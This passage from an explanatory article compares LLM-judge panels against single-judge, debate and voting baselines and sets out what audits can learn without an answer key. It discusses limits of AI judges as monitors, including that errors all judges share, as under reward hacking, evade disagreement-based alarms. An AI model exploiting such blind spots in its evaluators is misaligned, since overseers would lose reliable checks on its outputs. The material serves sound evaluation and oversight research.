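The baselines are the plain vote and the best single judge. In Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), only 9.95% of three-model panels beat their strongest member on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and 0.61% on MuSiQue. The other two models overrode the strongest member's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

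Choosing the strongest model on the same items used for scoring favours that model, because some of its lead is luck. When Kim chose it on half of the items and scored on the other half, the shares of panels that beat it rose to 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4%. In the invented audit, suppose the judge that did best on the tuning items is right on 831 of the 1,000. The override rule is right on 827, so the owner has no reason to run all five judges.

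A third baseline uses the same amount of computing differently. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debated for three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents reread one another's answers, so a fair comparison has to count input tokens as well as generated ones.

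The token budget should also be realistic. *PACE* (2026) discusses a comparison by Tran and Kiela in which debate beat a single agent by 7.7 points when each system had 100 tokens for reasoning, a limit that cut off the reasoning of both. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

If a model combines the voters' answers, the comparison needs one more control. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, the combining model was 9.3 points more accurate on MultiHopRAG when shown candidate answers from two models than when shown one candidate twice. Most of that difference arose because repeating an answer made the combining model less accurate. With two candidates, it was only 1.0 point more accurate than with one candidate shown once, and 3.0 points less accurate than with no candidates, although either of these two differences could be due to chance.

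### What an audit can learn without an answer key

Disagreement sets a minimum on the number of errors. If two judges give different verdicts on 20 of 100 yes-or-no items, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge has made 10 or more errors. If they agree on everything, they could both be right every time or wrong every time. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, extends this reasoning to larger groups. Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses it to build an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must be below a required accuracy. Judges can still be below that accuracy without setting off the alarm.

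Contradictions can reveal some errors that judges share. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, each has accepted a false one. If both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

On three datasets, when two models accepted the same claim from a pair, that claim was false in 8% to 37% of cases, but the check could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues also proved that, without labels or further assumptions, nobody can rule out that every claim both models accept is false.

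*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that numerical scores alone cannot reveal an error that all judges share, because such an error leaves their disagreement unchanged. Detecting it requires an outside reference that does not share the judges' mistakes. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) tried to estimate how far a reference set shares those mistakes, but every real panel tested failed the preliminary check of the method's assumptions.

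An auditor can still run planted-evidence tests, because whoever writes the items knows the answers. For ordinary items, the owner can have experts label a small random sample without seeing the panel's verdicts. The sample should include unanimous verdicts, because reviewing only split votes misses the errors that all the judges share. If experts check 100 random unanimous verdicts and find no mistakes, the error rate among unanimous verdicts is probably below 3%. The same check on the nine-judge panel would have found about nine mistakes.
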